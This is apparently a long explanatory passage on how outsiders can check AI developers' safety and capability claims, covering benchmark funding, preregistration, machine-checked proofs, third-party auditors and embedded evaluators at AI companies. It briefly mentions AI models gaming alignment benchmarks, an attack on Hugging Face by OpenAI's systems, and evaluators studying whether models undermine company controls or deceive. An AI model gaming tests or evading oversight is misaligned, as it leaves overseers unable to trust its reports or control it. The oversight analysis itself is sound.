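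A developer can play down a risk without saying anything false. In the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose along with models' general abilities. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

Developers can also gain from playing up danger. A company that warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is very good with software. In 2025, Anthropic announced that attackers had used Claude for espionage. According to one critique, summarised on the Longterm Wiki, which also raised the possibility of a commercial motive, the company left out the technical details that security teams normally publish so that others can check for the same attack. Missing details don't prove such a motive, since a company may have other reasons to withhold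 them, but without them readers have to take the company's word.

Companies have incentives to make both frightening and reassuring claims, so a frightening claim isn't automatically more honest. It helps to ask whether the company could benefit from the particular statement. A developer wins no customers by admitting that it left the bioweapon filters off for eleven months, so that admission is almost certainly true. The same goes for Anthropic's statement, in its risk report on Mythos Preview, that its processes had contained errors and that its standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists other embarrassing disclosures in the August report, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

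Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating is harder to interpret. It published the new rating on August 14, two weeks after disclosing the incidents and ten days after AISI reported its own. Leaving the rating at "very low" would have looked odd. The company also lost little in the short term, since it kept selling its models. Amodei offers stronger examples of decisions that required sacrifice, such as supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and building strict biological safeguards. Mowshowitz agrees that these required substantial sacrifice, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

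Admissions also support only part of what a company says. A developer that discloses four problems may have left out a fifth, either deliberately or because it never found it. When Anthropic raises its risk rating from "very low" to "low", a reader can readily believe that the risk is no longer very low, because admitting the increase goes against the company's interest. But the claim that the risk is still low favours the company selling the model, so it needs as much independent evidence as before.

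## Designing an independent check for papers and for model releases

METR could judge Anthropic's risk reports only after the company had chosen the tests, run them and written the argument. Outsiders can learn much more about both model releases and academic papers if they start checking earlier. A full check has five parts.

| Part of the check | University lab | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim and the test beforehand | Registers the hypothesis, sample size and analysis before collecting data | Names the tests and thresholds before training ends |
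| Keep a record of every run | Lists every study and analysis, including abandoned ones | Logs every model variant, prompt and setting tried |
| Open the materials | Shares data and code | Stores prompts and transcripts, and keeps the tested version of the model available |
| Have someone else repeat the test | Another team collects new data | An outsider runs a held-out test |
| Publish the outcome whatever it is | The journal accepts the study before results exist | The developer agrees in advance that the tester may publish |

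The parts of the check depend on one another. A threshold set in advance means little if a developer set ten and reports only one. A rerun is hard to interpret if nobody knows which version of the model produced the original score.

### Fixing the claim and the test beforehand

In a registered report, a journal reviews a study before anyone knows how it will turn out:

1. The authors submit their hypothesis and methods before they collect any data.
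2. Reviewers criticise the plan while the authors can still change it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result.
4. The authors run the study, and reviewers check that they followed the plan or explained any departure from it.

The promise removes most of the reward for a positive result, so authors have less reason to try five analyses and keep the best one.

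In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018, and in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers who tested only true hypotheses with a power of 0.8, and published everything, would get positive results 80% of the time, well below the observed 96%. If half of their hypotheses were true and the false positive rate were 0.05, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 42.5%, which is close to the 44% in registered reports. Other combinations of power and the share of true hypotheses could also produce 44%, but 96% would require power close to 1 and hypotheses that are almost always true.

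Authors in this comparison chose which format to use, so they may have saved registered reports for ideas they doubted, such as disputed findings they wanted to replicate. Direct replications can't explain the whole gap, because the preprint *An excess of positive results* found it nearly as large without them. In a different count, cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 60% of registered reports had null results, five times the rate in regular articles.

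Preregistration, in which authors file a plan but get no promise of publication, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) describes two comparisons in psychology that grouped preregistered studies with some registered reports. In the first, 64% of the studies in this group had positive results, compared with 79% of other studies; in the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. The paper's own comparison found no lower share of positive results among preregistered studies. Journals can still reject null results from preregistered studies, and a plan restrains authors only if someone compares the finished paper with it.

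*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. This is evidence against some researchers' worry that registered reports will be dull.

*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* makes the deeper criticism that a field could produce only replicable findings without them adding up to an understanding of anything. Registration has the same limit for AI. A developer could register a school maths test in advance, report the score honestly and still be wrong to call it a test of reasoning.

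Medicine has a longer record with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

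The before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. In their list, 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before 2000, so some researchers may have registered their outcomes long after planning the trial.

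The later trials offer a better clue. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the two real successes were among the 12. That is almost the same rate as before 2000. Better heart care can't explain this result, because the comparison is between what the same trials reported and what they could have reported under looser rules.

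Null results are also common in newer trials. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) examined 35 fertility trials in four leading medical journals, of which 25 showed no significant effect on the main outcome. It did not compare registered trials with unregistered ones, so it adds little to the case for registration.

An AI developer's plan could be equally specific. For example, the developer might commit to treating its next model as able to help novices make a chemical weapon if the model scores above 40% on a named test, with tools switched on and ten attempts per task. The developer should file the plan before training ends, and preferably before it starts, because staff can test unfinished versions during training. Some abilities will be unexpected, so the developer can still report tests it thought of later if it labels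 them as unplanned, but it has less excuse for choosing a danger threshold after seeing the score.

### Recording every run

The FDA's full list of antidepressant trials shows how much a record can reveal. Records help with AI research too. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of AI-generated projects in which the auditor judged far more cases correctly with access to records of the work than from the manuscript alone.

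For a model release, the log would contain the date, model version, test, prompt, settings and score of each run, including runs that staff stopped early. Suppose a developer tries four variants of a model with three prompts each on five benchmarks, and publishes the best score on each benchmark. The log would contain 60 scores, 12 for each one published. If the variants and prompts were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the best of 12 would be about 4.9 points too high on average. Even without the rest of the log, a reader who knew that each published score was the best of 12 could make a rough correction.

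A log's reliability depends on the company's willingness to fill it in. An assessor could find test runs that staff had left out by comparing the log with the company's computing records. University labs have fewer automatic records, so an outsider would have more trouble detecting an analysis that a researcher ran on a laptop and deleted.

### Opening the materials

Shared data and code make academic papers much easier to reproduce, as SCORE found. For a model release, the equivalent materials are the prompts, the model's full answers, the grading software and the exact model version. Companies often update a model without changing its name, so an outsider who reruns a March test in June may be testing a different version.

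A model's full answers can also expose mistakes in the test that its scores alone would not reveal. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, made a benchmark called TheoPhysEval from 50 problems whose solutions physicists had never published. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When Raju's team gave the model the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the errors were in the solutions. About one in ten of the expert-written solutions were indeed wrong, and the model's corrected score was 49 out of 50.

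### Who controls the questions

A dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, shows why a developer should not control the tests of its own models. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which Epoch did not get until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

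Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI owned all 300 problems and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

A developer that has a benchmark's answers could inflate its score by training on them, or by keeping whichever version of its model does best on the problems. In a reply reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material for training, but that wording doesn't cover choosing between versions.

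None of this is evidence that OpenAI cheated. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that the company had reported its score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as writing that Epoch, which made the benchmark, "can't vouch for it" before testing the model on the reserved problems.

Epoch's descriptions of the reserved problems also changed. It first said that a set OpenAI had not seen served as a safeguard. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that the set did not exist yet. Epoch then explained that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems but not the solutions.

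Withholding the solutions is an improvement, but it does not create a true held-out test, because a company with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them. Fifty problems are also too few to detect a modest advantage. If a model's true score is 50% on both the reserved problems and the other 250, chance alone could easily make the two measured scores differ by up to 15 points.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI kept ownership of the problems, including the reserved ones. Under a stricter arrangement, the tester would own the problems and give the developer nothing before the test. The developer would still receive the questions when the model runs on its servers, so the tester would need either a promise that the company will delete them or new questions for the next model.

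The tester also needs a guarantee that it can publish a bad result. Journals give authors this guarantee in a registered report, and without it most of those null results might have gone unpublished. Before a test, a developer can sign an agreement that lets the tester publish any score by a fixed date. Epoch's right to publish its own FrontierMath evaluations was therefore one of the better terms in its contract, which had much worse terms on disclosing the funding.

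### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can check a result with almost no trust in its author. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The kernel rejects the whole proof if a single step fails.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, from an Italian technology company, explains what else needs checking. The author may have marked a gap with the placeholder "sorry", or added an assumption that does the hard work. A program can search for both. But a person has to decide whether the formal theorem means the same as the claim in the announcement. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, a famous open problem, and accidentally writes "odd" in place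 of "prime". The statement becomes trivial, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it without complaint.

In the incentive model, the kernel reduces the false-pass rate for errors in a proof's steps to almost zero, so it hardly matters how much the author stands to gain. OpenAI published a Lean version of its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and anyone can run the check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

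Machine checking also works for proofs far too long for people to read. The Chinese science outlet 果壳, in *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), reports that a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of machine-checked code. Reading that code at one line every ten seconds would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 working years, while reading the theorem and the definitions it relies on would take far less time.

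Most other claims have no comparable check. Nobody can write "this model poses a low risk" in Lean, because there is no formal definition of the risk or complete description of how people will use the model.

### Two expert reviews in November 2026

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists tested the comparison of theorem and claim. Physicists use the theory to describe the strong nuclear force but had never proved that its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions. Five experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, agreed to review the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on November 3 that they were checking that the definitions in the Lean version matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

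They found a problem that the kernel could not have caught. The theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the mathematical claim held up. In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction rests on, which weakened the implied claim about how much of the work was new.

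The committee had withheld the proof during the review, which many mathematicians disliked. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported on November 5 that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147-page written proof would have to wait. On November 25 the committee released everything it was still withholding, labelled as unassessed and with a list of known problems. Its members still favour a short, fixed delay so that a proof can be published with an account of what it establishes. But they decided that a group that applies such a policy should not also set it, and that physicists should discuss the matter openly before the committee delays any further releases.

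The other review concerned lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand future quantum computers. On November 16, Anthropic showed several cryptographers results found by its models. The most prominent was a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind US encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which the cryptographers' panel published two weeks later, found that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards.

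The difficulty was again in working out what a theorem meant in practice. Anthropic's attack is quasi-polynomial, which means that for a lattice of size n, the number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n). That is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. But the formula leaves out constants, and these turn out to be enormous. Without them, the standards' n = 256 gives 256^(log₂ 256), or 2^64, which sounds dangerously small. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of the standards. The best older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible.

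Anthropic did not claim to have broken anything. It said its research posed no real-world risk to today's security, as *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, agreed that the results do not break lattice cryptography. The panel was useful mostly to readers who could not have judged the formula themselves, and it also warned that the attack will probably improve.

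CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each, which is the code-breaking equivalent of a log of every run. The effort matters because a failed attack is better evidence of security if the attacker spent a month on it than an afternoon. Anthropic had reported finding no better attack on mainstream systems that use less structured lattices, and the panel counted this, together with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure.

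### Matching the check to the claim

Few claims need all five parts in full. The table lists the minimum evidence that would be enough for each of five common kinds of claim.

| Claim | Least evidence that would do |
|---|---|
| A score on a public model | The exact version, prompts and settings, the number of attempts, and one outside rerun; new questions if the developer could have seen the old ones |
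| A score on an unreleased model | A held-out test run by an outsider on a fixed version, with written confirmation of whether customers will get that version |
| A scientific discovery | The full proof or data, and specialists who check that the result is correct, new and the one announced; for an experiment, a replication by another lab |
| The strength of a safeguard | Attacks by skilled outsiders, with the hours spent and all successes reported; results with the safeguard off and on; proof that it is running wherever the company uses the model |
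| An overall statement of low risk | A stated probability and thresholds fixed beforehand; an outsider who has seen the private evidence and may publish disagreement; a measured rate at which the company's methods miss known problems |

A public model needs the least independent checking because anyone can repeat the test, as Epoch did with GPQA Diamond. For an unreleased model, an outside test may be the only one people outside the company ever see, so its questions have to be new.

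The last requirement for a statement of low risk, measuring how often the company's methods miss problems, is the hardest to meet. The company could ask an outsider to hide known faults in transcripts or train them into copies of a model. If the company's staff found all 60 hidden faults, the true miss rate for faults of that kind would be below about 5%, at 95% confidence. A real fault may still be harder to find than any the outsider thought of, so even finding all 60 would support the statement only for models not much more capable than those tested.

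The table applies to universities too. An academic team that announces a safeguard is strong should report how many hours were spent attacking it, as a company would. A team that claims a model failed a medical test should keep the model's answers and name the version tested, since the developer may want to show that the settings were poor.

### Cost and delay

Running a model on a good test is now very cheap. GPT-6 Astra's correct answers on TheoPhysEval cost less than $3 each on average, or under $150 for all 49. Writing the questions is much more expensive. Each one would take a leading physicist about a day to solve, and the contributors had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project. If a physicist's day is worth $1,000 (an invented figure), 50 questions cost at least $50,000. The benchmark was also useful for only one generation of models, and Raju told Kagan-Kans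 that he would not make another.

A $50,000 check would cost a thousandth of the $50 million the invented developer has at stake, but more than the university lab's entire $20,000 study. It makes sense to ask every lab to register its plans and share its data, both of which cost little, but to pay for a replication only when people are about to rely on the finding. Large trials can repay their costs many times over when they change what doctors do. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that the Women's Health Initiative, which tested hormone treatment, returned about $140 for every dollar spent, though few studies matter that much.

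Waiting for a test result can cost a developer more than the test itself. If the invented developer's $50 million came in evenly over a year, a two-week wait would cost it up to $1.9 million. The lattice panel took two weeks, and the Yang–Mills committee took at least three to report on OpenAI's first submission. Both waits are much shorter than the five to six months a paper spends at a main AI conference, but long for a market where companies release new models every few weeks.

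A company can publish some claims before outsiders check them. It can announce its coding scores on release day, mark them as preliminary and let outsiders rerun the tests afterwards, because a wrong score does little harm in the meantime. It should wait for the outside result when an error could do serious damage before anyone noticed, as with a claim about a safeguard against biological weapons. Registering the test plan adds almost no delay, since staff can write it while the model is still in training.

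### Trade secrets and dangerous detail

Developers can reasonably object that a full log would show rivals how they build their models. But a developer can keep the log private and still prove later that it was not changed. The developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the log and publishes only the hash. Changing one word in the log would give a completely different hash, so an assessor who sees the log months later can recompute the hash to confirm that the log is the original.

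A company could exploit this method by filing ten plans with different thresholds and later revealing only the one its model passed. A public register that numbers every filing would close this loophole, because readers could ask about the other nine. Hashes also can't prove that the log was complete when it was hashed, so the assessor still needs to compare it with other records.

Other parts of the check reveal little that rivals could use. A tester can run a held-out test without learning how the company trained the model. In an extreme case, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, anyone can verify the result without access to the model that found it. The objection is strongest for an overall statement of low risk, because the most informative evidence may be about training methods and internal use. An outsider then has to see private material, and the public has to rely partly on that person's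 judgment. There is no good estimate of how much such disclosures would harm a company.

A better reason for secrecy is that publishing dangerous details could hurt people who have no part in the dispute. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. These weaknesses are different from the lattice results and do not affect the new US standards. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and have not published the attacks.

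Readers therefore can't check the claim themselves, but they have more than the companies' word. The government referred to the discoveries in its own announcement three days earlier and called for a faster move to the new standards. Both companies also say they now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The work is expensive, and they would have little reason to rush it if they didn't believe the finding.

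The same approach could work for tests of biological or chemical abilities. A developer could give the questions and transcripts to a small group of outside specialists. The group could publish its verdict, the number of tasks, the hours spent and any disagreement among its members, but not the questions or the model's answers. A university that found a new way to get past a model's safeguards should follow the same procedure, since the method would be just as dangerous in a journal as in a release report.

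## Choosing who checks, on what terms and with what legal force

A company that shows secret or dangerous evidence to a few outside specialists is asking everyone else to trust them. Other people can't repeat the check, so they have to judge the checker's position instead. Four questions help:

1. Who chose the checker, and who pays?
2. What may the checker see?
3. Who can stop the report or cut parts of it?
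4. What happens after a bad finding?

The answers can point in different directions. An assessor might work for free and still see only the files that the company picked out.

### Peer reviewers

A journal's editor chooses the reviewers, who usually work unpaid. Many journals let authors suggest names, and some authors have abused this. In 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers linked to a ring of fake reviewer accounts, and in 2015 BioMed Central retracted 43 over fabricated reviews. In a small field, even honest reviewers are often the author's rivals, friends or former colleagues.

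Journal reviewers see little beyond the manuscript. The author can't block a review or cut parts of it, but most journals don't publish reviews, so readers don't learn what the reviewers objected to.

A negative review also has limited consequences. An author whose paper is rejected can send it to another journal, whose reviewers usually won't see the earlier reports. If a flawed paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at each journal, its chance of getting published after three independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. A developer that can replace a critical assessor with a new one has the same advantage.

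### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying checkers comes from factory audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to commission regular environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who sent the readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years, as described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

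They left about half of the plants under the old rules. For the others, they made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to remeasure a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Remeasuring pollution at plants in both groups showed how often auditors had misreported it. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

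Auditors passed 93% of plants, but only 41% were within the limit. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a passing report. Even if auditors had passed every plant within the limit, only 44% of passing plants would have been within it (41/93), compared with 41% of all plants.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in 29% of cases. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%, which would bring the rate to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Plants under the new system, especially the heaviest polluters, also cut their pollution.

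Because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

### What carries over to AI

Random assignment would help even with few qualified assessors. Suppose there are four, and one is much more lenient than the rest. A developer that chooses freely can always pick the lenient one, but under random assignment it would get that assessor a quarter of the time. The draw would have to exclude assessors with a conflict of interest, which might leave only one or two.

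Paying for checks centrally looks affordable. If six developers each put $10 million a year into a common fund, the fund would receive $60 million a year. For comparison, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

A second team could also recheck a report by searching the same transcripts, or by looking for faults that an outsider had hidden in them. If the team rechecks one report in five at random, an assessor who files five false reports has a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked.

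The main difference is that Gujarat's engineers could compare a chimney reading with a legal limit, while AI assessors have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra notes that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. Without a standard, two honest assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so rechecks would catch fewer false reports.

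Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants for high readings, which probably helps explain why truthful audits led to less pollution. An assessor without a regulator's backing has to rely mainly on publicity.

There is also no evidence that AI assessors falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. Some take no fees from the companies they assess, but they still depend on those companies for access. An assessor that expects to need access again has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

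### A veto nobody used and redactions that mattered

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that contract terms alone don't determine how much the public learns. Anthropic could veto publication of the October 2026 review of its misalignment claims, or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic gave feedback on the draft but changed none of their conclusions.

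Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The October review had stricter written terms but was published without redactions. This is probably because the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, while METR saw extensive private data for the November assessment. An assessor with more access usually learns more secrets, so the company has more to redact.

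A veto does harm even when the company doesn't use it, because readers can't be sure they are seeing every review. If a company commissioned ten confidential reviews, vetoed the three most critical and let the other seven appear unchanged, each published review would be accurate, but the set would be misleading. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this.

As a partial remedy for redactions, METR had negotiated permission to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers who know that evidence is missing can be more cautious, as they can when a developer admits to running a benchmark but won't give the score.

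That still leaves readers relying on METR's judgment. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion, but outside experts can't see the redacted evidence. Anthropic may have had good reasons for every redaction, but the redactions still make the evidence less useful to outsiders.

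METR had an earlier, intermediate arrangement for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and the review covered the redactions Anthropic planned for the public version. This lets an outsider judge whether a company is withholding material because it is secret or because it is embarrassing, without making the material public.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

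Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden goals, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught incidents like the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that a dangerous model could do damage inside a company long before release. Testing the model alone won't reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as a failure to monitor every model in use.

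In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

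Six METR employees have equipment, desks and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto their conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the terms METR had agreed to earlier for the October review.

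OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.
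- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

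Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

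Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. This is the most important restriction, because customers and academics can test released models themselves, while the public has no other way to get results about internal ones. The board committee will see those results, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

Apollo Research's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also allow it to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

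| Assessment | What the assessor may see | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive private data | Any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | Certain sensitive findings |
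| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, and employees' remarks that nobody has confirmed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

### The case against the embedded assessors

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly want more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can tell assessors what they have missed. If an employee who isn't on Apollo Research's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive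 conversation, so a worried employee may well decide not to get in touch.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and one of its staff wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised, though it may still produce useful findings.

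Secrecy has some justification, because assessors can be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A company could respond by making assessors work on the company's machines, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, without restricting what they can read.

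A more basic objection is that METR isn't independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, for four reasons.

The first is social. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

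Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

METR accepts no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a programme at the research institute RAND. Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up with METR, but admits to having no proof.

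Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and that bank regulators have legal authority.

The objection about revocable access is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. METR could be honest and still lose its access to Anthropic after one damaging report. Revoking that access would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but only Anthropic decides whether to accept that.

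The objection about size is weaker. Auditors of any large organisation check a sample, and six people with good search tools can check a few important claims thoroughly. But they need to choose the sample themselves. They can't monitor everything Anthropic does, so if they report nothing about some part of the company, that isn't evidence that the part is safe.

METR's record is the best reply to concerns about its social ties. A month after Gyges's article, METR wrote in a published review that Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Assessors who were merely protecting their friends would be unlikely to write that. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings each time, and readers can't tell whether a team without such ties would have done the same. A second assessor from a different social circle would help more than further disclosures from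 METR.

METR has also described its role more modestly than some of its admirers have. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

Gyges would prefer a real auditor with enforceable powers. Experience with financial auditing suggests that this would help but not be enough. Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did, although US law requires listed companies to leave this to a committee of independent directors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board rechecks some of the audits, and in 46% of those it inspected in 2023, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, professional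 licences and legal liability don't guarantee careful work.

### Rules on outside audits

In September 2026, six companies signed an accord on advanced AI with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In early December they agreed to dates, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
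| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its pledges |

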